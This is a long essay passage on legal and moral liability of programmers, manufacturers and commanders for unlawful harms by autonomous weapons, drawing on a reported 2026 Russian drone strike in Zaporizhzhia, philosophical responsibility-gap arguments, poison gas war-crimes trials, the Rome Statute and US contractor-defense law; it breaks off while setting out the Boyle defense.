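# Should manufacturers and programmers be liable for unlawful harms by autonomous weapons?

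## The accountability gap argument and the Zaporizhzhia drone strike

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages a target without intervention by a human operator. Armed forces have used narrow versions for years, mainly to stop incoming missiles and shells. Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun are the usual examples. Newer designs rely on machine learning, in which developers train software on thousands of example images until it can recognise a target, instead of writing out rules for recognising one.

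When soldiers kill civilians unlawfully, a court can look for the person who decided to fire. With an autonomous weapon there may be no such person, and lawyers, philosophers and governments disagree about who should be held responsible instead. Candidates include the developer, meaning any person or company that designs, programs, trains or tests the weapon, and the manufacturer, the company that makes and sells it. According to the accountability gap argument, no court could hold any person or company, including developers and manufacturers, liable for an autonomous weapon's unlawful harm. "Unlawful" in this debate mostly means in violation of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets.

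For most of its history, the debate relied on hypothetical examples. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three people in Ukraine, and investigators and reporters have since described in some detail how its targeting worked.

### The strike of 6 July 2026

The drone was a Molniya, which is cheap, mass-produced and looks like a large model aeroplane. On 6 July it flew toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine about nine miles from the front, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The fullest account is *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report that draws on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others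 in the city.

By that account, the operators sent the drone to a particular gas station. Once it got close, the onboard software selected the exact point to hit, without a human pilot picking or approving it. That point was most likely the propane tanks, because the developers had trained the software to recognise and strike such tanks.

The software ran on a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that the American chip company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia identified the module from the newspaper's photographs. It said that it sells the product to students, developers and startups but not in Russia, and that resellers offer it widely. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Nvidia also said it cannot track each device after sale. The article cites US officials who name China and Hong Kong as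 the main transshipment points for restricted technology bound for Russia, and a Ukrainian estimate that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons come through China. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators have tied the module to four families of Russian weapons. One of them, a cruise missile, contained a board made in March 2025, well after Western export restrictions began.

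The recovered drones had cameras but no antennas, and the fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted anything. This suggests that nobody was steering them, but it is weak evidence that they chose their own targets, since a drone can fly to stored coordinates without a radio link. DroneXL argues that a drone of that kind would have no use for a Jetson, but the same article describes an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, that used the module to navigate by matching camera images against stored pictures of the terrain. The module's code is better evidence. It was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they could read in it which types of object the drone was to attack.

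These sources are Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia, and outsiders have seen only part of what they describe. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, points out that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. The reporters photographed modules from two other drones. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, nonetheless regards the strike as the first documented case of a Russian self-targeting drone killing civilians.

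Accounts also differ on what went wrong. Katola's (2026) headline, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, suggests that the software picked out the victims. The OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026), which records the concern of the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, likewise describes drones killing civilians without human intervention. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* states that the drone did not strike its chosen target, and The Insider agrees, reporting that it failed to get round a building.

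On the reported facts, the drone crashed on its way to a kind of object that people had taught it to seek. This matters legally, because if the software had mistaken sheltering people for a propane tank, the failure would lie in recognition, a behaviour that nobody programmed by hand. A propane tank at a city gas station is normally a civilian object, so the more serious wrong may have been committed before launch, when somebody decided what the drone should look for. Russia could argue that the station fuelled military vehicles, and a court would have to settle that. But the pattern of attacks does not suggest a fault in a single drone. Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor counted 54 drone hits on gas stations in the 24 days to 27 July, with four deaths, and local air defence officials say that the autonomous tests have concentrated on pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices.

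### Who might answer, and in what sense

At least six parties had a hand in the deaths:

- the operator who launched the drone and set the gas station as its destination
- the commander who ordered or allowed the attack
- the programmers who trained the software and made propane tanks a class of target
- the manufacturer that built the Molniya
- Nvidia, which made a component and did not know where this one would end up
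- the Russian state

Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses an earlier Ukrainian test of a self-targeting system. It considers much the same candidates (engineers, company, commander) and finds it unclear which of them is accountable. This is partly because "accountable" can mean being to blame, being punishable or having to pay compensation.

Moral blame depends on what a person knew, could control and chose to do, and it doesn't require a court. Criminal liability is punishment by a court for a crime, and it usually requires a guilty state of mind. Civil liability is a court order to compensate a victim. It may rest on carelessness or a defective product, and it doesn't require intent. A programmer can therefore deserve blame without having committed a crime, and a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect that no individual deserves blame for.

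The responsibility gap that philosophers discuss is the claim that nobody is morally to blame for what a learning machine does, while the accountability gap that lawyers discuss concerns punishment and payment. Writers often move from blame to liability without an argument, and have done so since the paper that named the responsibility gap.

### Machines that their makers cannot predict

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the German computer scientist Matthias started from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for a machine. If the machine works as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for what happens. If it doesn't, for example because a car's brakes fail, the manufacturer is responsible instead. In both cases, responsibility lies with whoever had control, meaning whoever could have known what the machine would do and acted on that knowledge.

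A learning machine's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, so Matthias argues that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can, in principle, predict it. He concludes that neither has the control needed to be morally responsible "or liable". Society can either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility.

The words "or liable" do not follow from the rest of the argument, because the ability to predict a harm matters much less to compensation than to blame or to most crimes. Many legal systems make the owner of a dangerous animal pay for its bites, though no owner can predict whom it will bite, and manufacturers pay for some defects that they took reasonable care to avoid.

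Even for blame, much depends on how far people must be able to predict a harm to be responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents Matthias's claim as a matter of degree: the less people can control a technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This is easier to accept than the "in principle" version, and it leaves room for partial blame. The Molniya is well toward the controllable end of the range. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Whoever trained it could not have predicted which tank it would pick or which wall it would hit, but they knew what kind of object it would fly at and that such objects are found in cities.

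### Sparrow's elimination

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied the problem to war. Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. In his example, the aircraft has not malfunctioned. It knows that the soldiers are surrendering and has its own reasons for killing them. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime. Sparrow asked who should be tried when an autonomous aircraft does it, and considered the possible defendants.

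Sparrow argued that the programmers are not responsible unless they designed the system negligently. If they warned the army that the system might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. And an autonomous system is supposed to make choices that its designers did not foresee, so blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. He held that the commander is not responsible either, because orders influence the machine but do not determine what it does, and that the machine cannot be responsible because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow also held that a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Since nobody can be for the deaths these weapons cause, he concluded that using them is unethical.

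Sparrow's argument is weakest where it clears the programmers. Warning the buyer only passes the blame to the commander, whom Sparrow then clears for a different reason. The comparison with parents has a worse problem. Parents stop answering for their children when the children can answer for themselves, and Sparrow denies that a machine ever can. A small child is a closer comparison, and parents do answer for what they let a small child get hold of. Parents also don't raise their children to kill, and they don't pick the targets.

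Michael Robillard makes a related point in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*. Sparrow's argument requires a weapon that makes genuine decisions, because otherwise its makers would be to blame, but there is a gap only if the weapon is not responsible for those decisions. Robillard considers that combination incoherent. He argues that a machine that really decides is responsible for what it does, and that otherwise the responsibility belongs to the people whose decisions it carries out.

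Sparrow could reply that some agents, such as child soldiers, do fall in between, because they can choose but cannot be held responsible for their choices. A future weapon might be like that, but the Molniya is not, because it does not act for reasons. Its software matched camera images to a category that people had supplied. Sparrow's exception for negligence may cover this case, because a developer who trains a drone to dive at gas stations without checking whether it can clear the apartment building next door has been careless in an ordinary way.

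### Heyns's options

Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the problem in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. His list of people who might be held responsible was longer than Sparrow's and included political leaders and those who build or sell the hardware. Heyns wrote that if a weapon's nature made it impossible to hold anyone responsible, states should treat its use as unethical and unlawful. But he also proposed several ways to address the problem.

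States could amend the rules on commanders' liability to cover robots. They could make manufacturers pay under something like strict product liability, although Heyns doubted it was fair to expect victims to sue a distant company over a machine that no single person fully understands. They could require armed forces to assign responsibility before using the weapon, or split it among those who might be held responsible. They could require recording devices and a review of the footage after every lethal use. Or they could rely more on state responsibility and less on individual responsibility.

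Assigning responsibility in advance answers Matthias and Sparrow well, because someone who accepts the post knowing that the machine is unpredictable cannot later complain of having had no control. But the scheme depends on the state that uses the weapon. An army trying out drones on an enemy's gas stations has little reason to appoint someone to take responsibility, and if it did, it might choose someone junior. Recording also depends on that state, although in Zaporizhzhia an unencrypted module accidentally provided some of the information a recorder would have.

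### From the gap to a ban

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, turned the worry into a legal case for prohibition. It argues that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for these weapons. Operators and commanders would mostly escape liability because the rules on intent and on superiors' duties are poorly suited to their situation. Programmers and manufacturers would escape criminal liability because they would seldom intend or foresee the particular killing, and they would escape civil liability in American courts because of immunities and the difficulty of proving a defect.

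The organisation sometimes writes of criminal acts "for which no one could be held responsible". Elsewhere it says only that people would be likely to escape responsibility, and it accepts that a court could convict a programmer or operator who meant to commit a crime. Only the weaker claim is consistent with that concession.

Human Rights Watch rejects the obvious response of widening the manufacturer's liability so that victims need to prove only that the weapon harmed them. It writes, "No-fault compensation is not the same as accountability." In its view, victims are entitled to see the guilty punished, future harm deterred and justice visibly done, and payment without a finding of fault gives them too little of that. The organisation also doubts that states could confine the weapons to safe uses once they had them. Its other objections, which no liability rule would resolve, include that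 machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters and should not make life-and-death decisions at all. It therefore asks states to prohibit the weapons' development, production and use.

The case for wider liability depends largely on what accountability means. It will appeal to people who think victims mainly need money and the truth about what happened, but not to those who think a war crime calls for a criminal conviction. The first group will also want to know why the cost of liability would not deter a manufacturer. Thousands of Ukrainian civilians have died in Russian airstrikes that did not involve autonomous weapons, and few of their families are likely to see anyone punished. The main obstacle is that Russia will not hand over suspects, and it would be just as large if a pilot had steered the Molniya into that wall. Human Rights Watch can fairly answer that the accountability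 gap it describes would persist even in front of a willing court, though closing that gap would not, by itself, have done much for the families in Zaporizhzhia.

The 2015 argument was also pre-emptive, made on the premise that such weapons did not yet exist. They now exist. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia, like the United States, opposes new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough. Accountability remains among the concerns in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which covers the September session in Geneva.

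Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) restated the accountability gap argument for modern AI. It treats the gap as a breach of the right to a remedy, which under human rights law applies in policing as well as in war. It also raises a new concern, that systems using AI may reach their results through "black box" processes. The organisation sees obstacles to convicting an operator over the unpredictable actions of a machine that the operator cannot understand, and argues that programmers and developers would be hard to hold liable under civil law. It now proposes a more selective ban, covering weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control or that target people, with regulation for the others.

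Opacity is a real difficulty, but some facts about an autonomous weapon are harder to recover than others. Investigators may never learn why the Molniya's software steered as it did in its last seconds, but they could still find out what its developers had trained it to attack, which is probably more useful for deciding who did wrong.

### Blame for building or fielding the weapon

The main philosophical reply to all these arguments is that people can be blamed for the earlier decisions that created the risk. Although nobody may have chosen the deaths of these three people, somebody chose to build a weapon whose behaviour they could not fully predict, and somebody chose to send it into a city. If the danger was serious and they knew of it, they are to blame for taking the risk, much as a drunk driver is to blame without having picked a victim. Matthias argues that unpredictability excuses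 the maker, but on this view it is part of the case against the maker.

Defenders of the accountability gap argument have two good answers. The first is that recklessness is usually a lesser wrong than deliberate killing, so a reckless programmer is not quite the war criminal Sparrow was looking for. The second, which is harder to meet, is that developers might test a weapon thoroughly and find that it harms fewer civilians than the alternatives. Kramer reports that some experts expect this, since a shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it is about to hit. Fielding the tested weapon might not be reckless at all. Nobody would then be to blame when it killed the wrong person, so the gap would be widest for the best weapons.

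This would not obviously be a scandal. People already accept that some deaths, including some in war, are accidents. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not produce a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. Compensation without blame seems sensible for a weapon that good, but a charge of recklessness is easy to justify when an experimental drone is aimed at gas stations.

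### Engineers who claim the responsibility

Some of the people who build military technology believe they share responsibility for how it is used. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. They wrote that the company could not outsource the moral responsibility for its technologies to third parties. Google let the contract lapse. In April 2025 Ibtihal Aboussad, a Microsoft engineer, interrupted a company celebration to protest its work for the Israeli military, and told colleagues by email that she had not signed up to write code that violates human rights. In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their companies not to let the Pentagon use their models to kill without human oversight.

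These statements count against the idea that developers are too remote from the killing to be responsible for it, since people close to the work disagree. But most are refusals of future work, not admissions about past deaths. Maven analysed video and did not select and engage targets.

An admission could not create liability either. A criminal conviction requires a crime that the law had already defined, an act by the accused that contributed to it and, usually, a guilty state of mind. A civil claim requires a court with jurisdiction, a claimant whom the law allows to sue and a legal ground for making the defendant pay. An engineer who feels responsible for the deaths in Zaporizhzhia does not meet any of these requirements by saying so. Such letters can be evidence, however. If a company's own staff warned it in writing that a weapon would kill the wrong people, the company will have trouble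 persuading a judge that nobody foresaw the deaths.

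## Criminal liability: the poison gas trials and what they mean for weapon developers

*Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) reports that no prosecutor had brought a war crimes case over an autonomous weapon or any other AI targeting system by May 2025. The nearest precedents for prosecuting developers are the trials of businessmen who sold poison gas, or an ingredient of it, to people who used it to kill civilians. Like most developers, these men were civilians who worked far from the killing.

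### The Zyklon B trial

Tesch and Stabenow, a Hamburg firm, distributed Zyklon B, a poison for killing lice and other vermin made almost entirely of prussic acid. The firm was the exclusive agent east of the river Elbe, where its customers included Auschwitz and other SS concentration camps. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried the firm's owner, Bruno Tesch, his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and its senior technician, Joachim Drosihn. The prosecution charged them with supplying gas used to exterminate Allied nationals in the camps, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used", as the law report *The Zyklon B Case* records.

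Most of the argument was about that knowledge. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, testified that in the autumn of 1942 he had read Tesch's report of a meeting with senior army officers. According to Sehm, the officers had complained that burying the Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic, and had proposed killing them with prussic acid. Tesch had suggested releasing it in an enclosed space, as he did for vermin, and had promised to train SS men in the method. Sehm had made a note of this but burned it the next day on a friend's advice. A stenographer testified that Tesch told her in about June 1942 that people were being gassed with Zyklon B, and that he seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied all of it.

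The evidence against Weinbacher was weaker. The Judge Advocate, who advised the court on the law, said that nothing Weinbacher had said or written directly showed that he knew the gas was being used to kill people. The prosecution relied on how the firm worked. Weinbacher ran it while Tesch travelled, up to 200 days a year, and he could read all the files. He also earned a commission on profits, which gave him a reason to watch the sales figures, and by early 1944 Auschwitz was taking nearly two tons of gas a month. His lawyer argued, reasonably, that killing people takes much less gas than killing insects, so the orders would not have looked suspicious. The court still convicted both men, and the British hanged them.

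The court acquitted Drosihn without giving reasons, probably because the Judge Advocate had directed that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the supply of gas to Auschwitz, no amount of knowledge could make him guilty. Drosihn was a zoologist who fumigated ships and inspected delousing chambers, and he had no part in sales.

The court did not explain any of its verdicts, so the case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. It still establishes that a civilian businessman can be a war criminal for what he sells, and the evidence against Weinbacher shows that a court may infer what a man knew from his position.

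### The van Anraat case

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Saddam Hussein's government thiodiglycol, a chemical with ordinary industrial uses that is also the last ingredient needed for mustard gas. He delivered more than 1,100 tons in twenty shipments between 1985 and early 1988. Other suppliers had withdrawn by then, leaving him Iraq's only source. Iraqi forces used mustard gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians and against Kurds in northern Iraq, killing thousands.

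In December 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. The appeal court raised this to 17 years in 2007. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009 but reduced the sentence to 16 and a half years because the proceedings had lasted so long.

The appeal court found that van Anraat knew his chemical was being used to make mustard gas and that Iraq had already used the gas in the long war it was fighting. According to the summary in the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, the court concluded that he was well aware the gas would be used in the ordinary course of events. It did not require him to know which villages Iraq would attack. The court also held that an accomplice's help need not be indispensable, as long as it promoted the crime or made it easier, but it found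 that Iraq's use of gas depended on van Anraat's supplies "to a decisive extent if not totally", in a judgment quoted at length in the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010). The judges thought he had acted purely for profit and did not count this in his favour.

Both courts held that his shipments made him an accomplice to the gas attacks, but they acquitted him of complicity in genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group as such. The trial court found no proof that he knew Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurdish population. The appeal court considered a lower standard, under which an accomplice need only have knowingly accepted a reasonable chance of genocide, and found that the evidence did not meet that standard either.

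The appeal court considered the victims' compensation claims too complex to decide in a criminal trial. A court in The Hague later ordered van Anraat to pay damages to some of the victims, as Liberties' *Dutch Businessman Must Pay Damages to Iraqi Victims of Mustard Gas* reports.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove against a programmer

In both cases, somebody else committed a crime, the supplier contributed to it, and the supplier knew what he was contributing to. Of these three elements, a programmer's contribution would usually be the easiest to prove. Tesch's lawyer argued that selling a product with legitimate uses, such as killing lice, was no war crime, but the court convicted Tesch. Targeting software has no comparable civilian use. A programmer also could not argue that somebody else would have written the code, because the Dutch courts do not require the help to have been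 indispensable.

But not everyone on the project would be liable. An engineer who chooses what the weapon will attack, or who can hold back a release, is in a position like Weinbacher's. Someone who maintains the camera driver is closer to Drosihn, as are many of the people who label training images. Nvidia's connection to the Zaporizhzhia strike, through a general-purpose component, is weaker still.

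Knowledge is harder to prove in cases about software than in cases about poison gas. Van Anraat could predict what mustard gas would do to anyone who breathed it. A programmer may know that a classifier makes mistakes without knowing when it will make them, or whether the army will use the weapon near civilians. But programmers keep test results, and they often go on updating a weapon after it has been used in combat. Those who keep working on a weapon after learning that it has hit civilians will find it hard to claim ignorance.

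Accomplice liability requires a crime by somebody else, and this is the hardest requirement to meet with autonomous weapons. The SS and the Iraqi government killed deliberately, so there was clearly a crime to assist. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians through a failure that neither the operator nor the commander expected, there may be no crime to which the programmer could be an accomplice.

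Prosecutors could avoid this problem by treating the programmer as the main offender. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (Bo, 2024) explores that route and sets complicity aside. On this view, programmers could be responsible for risks they could foresee and that fell within their own job. Bo would first ask whether a wrong identification came from a badly designed algorithm, which could make the programmer liable, or from images someone else had mislabelled, which usually would not. The distinction is sensible but may be hard to apply to a machine-learning system, where the design and the data jointly produce the error. A prosecutor would also have to show that the programmer's work caused the deaths despite what other people did in between.

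### The Rome Statute

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, in some respects requires more to convict an accomplice than the courts in Hamburg and The Hague did. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who aids a crime, including by providing the means, but only if the person acts "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Lawyers disagree about what those words require. If the accomplice must actually want the crime to happen, van Anraat might have escaped conviction, since he seems to have wanted only money. Tesch probably would not have, if Sehm was right that Tesch offered to train the killers.

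Article 25(3)(d) is more useful against suppliers. It covers people who contribute to a crime committed by a group acting with a common purpose. The contribution must be intentional, and the contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. In 2014 the court used this provision to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who helped supply weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. A developer who knew that a military unit meant to attack civilians, and who gave it a weapon for the attack, could fall under the same rule without sharing the unit's aims.

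Article 30 usually requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Being aware that it might occur is not enough. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) explains that this excludes recklessness, and that the court declined in Katanga's case to extend liability to people who merely foresee a risk and accept it.

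Other courts have been less strict. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians when it convicted General Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) likewise treats either intent or recklessness as sufficient for criminal liability under international law. So a reckless developer might avoid liability in the International Criminal Court but not in a national court that applies a broader rule.

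*The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* (Winter, 2021) argues that another route, the Yugoslavia tribunal's doctrine of joint criminal enterprise, could cover software developers in certain contexts. In its widest form, the doctrine makes members of a criminal plan liable even for crimes outside the plan, if they could foresee them. It would not cover a developer who never joined a criminal plan, and the Rome Statute does not include it.

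Timing is also a problem. War crimes must be connected to an armed conflict, but a developer may finish a weapon years before the war in which an army misuses it. During development, there may be no conflict to connect the work to and no particular crime for the developer to know about. Help given well before a crime can still lead to liability, as the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted, and van Anraat's first deliveries came about two years before the attacks for which he was convicted. But Iraq was already at war when he made those deliveries. Peacetime developers therefore have a good defence unless they knew what the buyer intended or kept supporting the weapon after the fighting started.

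### Applying the test to Zaporizhzhia

Whoever trained the Molniya's software to find propane tanks probably did so when Russia was already fighting in Ukraine, so they are unlikely to escape liability by arguing that they did the work before the war. Ukraine joined the International Criminal Court in January 2025, so the court can try Russians for war crimes committed on Ukrainian territory.

Suppose first that the developers only foresaw errors. Their tests had shown that the drone sometimes failed to clear a building, and they released it anyway. Under Article 30 they would probably not be criminally liable for the three deaths, because they knew only that such a crash could happen, not that it would. A Dutch court could instead ask whether they had accepted a reasonable chance of a crash, but the prosecution would still need to show that somebody else had committed a crime.

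Now suppose the developers knew that the software could not recognise civilians and would dive at a tank whoever was standing beside it. That knowledge alone would not make them criminals. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, points out that armed forces can lawfully use even a weapon that cannot recognise civilians where there are none, for example against tanks in a remote desert or from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes. The developers would also have to know that the army was going to use the weapon in cities. If they did, they would know to expect civilian deaths, and their position would be close to van Anraat's.

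The International Criminal Court might still not convict. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so prosecutors would have to argue that sending such a weapon into a city amounted to directing an attack at civilians, or that the attackers knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, given that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". A prosecutor might do better to start with the attack on the gas station. Deliberately directing an attack at a civilian object is a war crime even if the weapon misses. If the station was civilian and the operators knew it, they committed that crime when they launched the drone. Developers who trained the drone to attack such stations, knowing how the army would use it, could be accomplices.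 The prosecution would not have to prove that anyone expected the drone to hit an apartment building, but the case would fail if the station was a military target.

### Companies

The International Criminal Court cannot try the company that built the drone, because Article 25(1) of the Rome Statute limits its jurisdiction to natural persons, meaning human beings. France proposed including companies when states negotiated the treaty in 1998, but others objected, partly because many legal systems did not recognise corporate crime. The Nuremberg tribunal had earlier declared that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". In *Assessments of liability for violations of international law involving lethal autonomous weapons*, Stamp (2021) argues that companies are now involved in such crimes and that the law must address this.

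National courts can already try companies where their own law allows it, and the leading example is the French case against Lafarge. The cement company paid armed groups, including Islamic State, to keep a plant running in northern Syria during the civil war. In 2018 French investigating judges charged it with complicity in crimes against humanity. France's highest court held in 2021 that an accomplice to such crimes need not share the killers' aims. It is enough to help them knowing that they are committing or about to commit the crimes, even if the accomplice only wants to stay in business. In January 2024 the same court allowed the charge to stand. A trial of the company and several former executives opened in Paris in November 2025, but on charges of financing terrorism, which the judges had separated from the investigation into crimes against humanity.

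The 2021 ruling would help a prosecutor of weapon makers because it removes the excuse that the company was only interested in sales. But the French court was considering payments to an organisation whose whole purpose was criminal. Most arms manufacturers sell to national armies, which have lawful uses for weapons, so a prosecutor would need more evidence of what the company knew about its customer. Corporate prosecutions can still be costly. In 2022 Lafarge pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to support terrorist groups and agreed to pay about $778 million.

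### Whether commanders already answer

Some lawyers think developers are the wrong people to pursue, because the law already holds commanders responsible. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that this doctrine does not work for autonomous weapons, because a machine has no intent and so cannot commit a crime for the commander to prevent. Even if courts overlooked this, the commander might have had no reason to expect the particular attack, or no way to stop it once communications had failed.

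Schmitt, answering an earlier Human Rights Watch report, considers the machine's state of mind irrelevant because people program the weapon and decide to use it. Anyone who programs it to commit war crimes is responsible for them. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into an area where civilians and fighters are mixed commits a war crime, and so does the commander who orders it. A superior who knew about the operator's crime and did nothing is liable under the usual rules of command responsibility.

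Schmitt's argument is stronger where people knew what the weapon would do, because it doesn't require the machine itself to be guilty. But it doesn't help much when a weapon passes its tests and then fails in a way that its operator had no reason to expect, which is the case that most concerns Human Rights Watch. Both sides accept that deliberate misuse is a crime, but they still disagree about how much risk a person can knowingly take before taking it is also a crime.

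Bo expects the law to change on this point because humans will increasingly supervise weapons instead of firing them. The typical offence will then be a failure to intervene, and courts will have to ask which risks the accused could foresee and understand. Her 2025 article replies to Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who argues that armies already make mistakes for which nobody is punished, and that autonomous weapons matter only if they widen this gap. Bo thinks that we should not be content with the existing gap, and that calling something a "mistake" can hide failures by a whole organisation. This is a good argument for changing the law, but it does not show that the International Criminal Court could convict a reckless commander or programmer under Article 30 as it stands.

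Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose that judges adapt command responsibility by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Developers and procurement officers, as well as officers in the field, could then count as commanders. This would avoid the objection that machines commit no crimes, but only by dropping the requirement that a subordinate commit a crime, which protects defendants. The doctrine also fits developers badly, because a commander must have effective control over subordinates, and a company usually can't recall a drone it has delivered. Their other proposal, accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely, is closer to the poison gas cases, but "more likely" is a much lower standard than the one van Anraat met.

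A commander's guilt does not clear the supplier. An Iraqi tribunal convicted Ali Hassan al-Majid of the gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, and Dutch courts convicted van Anraat of supplying the means for attacks there and elsewhere. Looking only at the person nearest the harm can also leave out others who contributed to it. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, accident investigators found failings by both the safety driver and the company. Prosecutors charged the driver and dropped their investigation of Uber.

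### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's targeting systems in Gaza show how little a human decision-maker may add. Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Neither is an autonomous weapon, because an officer approves the target. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that the army relied on it although it knew about 10% of the identifications were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man.

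The Israeli military denied this account. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, the errors were foreseeable. Anyone who knew that the list had 37,000 people on it and an error rate of ten per cent knew that about 3,700 of them should not have been there. A prosecutor could argue that killing some of them was bound to happen in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that courts judge attacks one at a time, and that an officer who believes a man is probably a militant is not directing an attack at a civilian. Twenty seconds is too little time to verify a target properly, but the Rome Statute does not make inadequate verification a crime in itself.

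Bo knew of no prosecution of officers or developers over these systems. Autonomy cannot be the only reason for this, since an officer was supposed to approve every target. To prosecute the developers, a prosecutor would first have to establish who employed them. Scharf and Bazzy describe Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, as leading AI development together with universities and private companies. Officers commanding the unit's own programmers could be liable for the programmers' crimes under the ordinary rules of command responsibility. For civilian developers, a prosecutor would most likely have to prove complicity, as in the cases against Tesch and van Anraat.

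## Civil liability: US suits against defense contractors before and after Hencely v. Fluor

A civil claim avoids some of a prosecutor's difficulties, such as proving intent, and victims can sue a company as easily as a person. Most of the case law on suing weapon makers is American. Human Rights Watch concentrated on it in 2015 because American courts have a reputation as the friendliest in the world to plaintiffs and American companies are among the leaders in autonomous technology. The organisation inferred that victims who could not win in American courts were unlikely to win anywhere else.

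The US government is immune from lawsuits unless it consents to them. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress consented to many claims over careless acts by government employees but kept the government's immunity in some cases. The discretionary function exception covers policy choices, such as which weapon design to buy. The combatant activities exception covers claims arising out of combat in wartime. Neither exception applies to contractors, because they are private parties, but courts have protected them through preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Injury claims normally rest on state law, and courts have reasoned that a suit against a contractor can conflict with the same federal interests that the exceptions protect.

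### Boyle and the escape hatch

In April 1983, a Marine Corps helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but could not get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was useless under water because it opened outward. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal law can block such a claim. It sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify how it had assessed the evidence.

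Under the government contractor defense, as Justice Antonin Scalia set it out, a maker is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not

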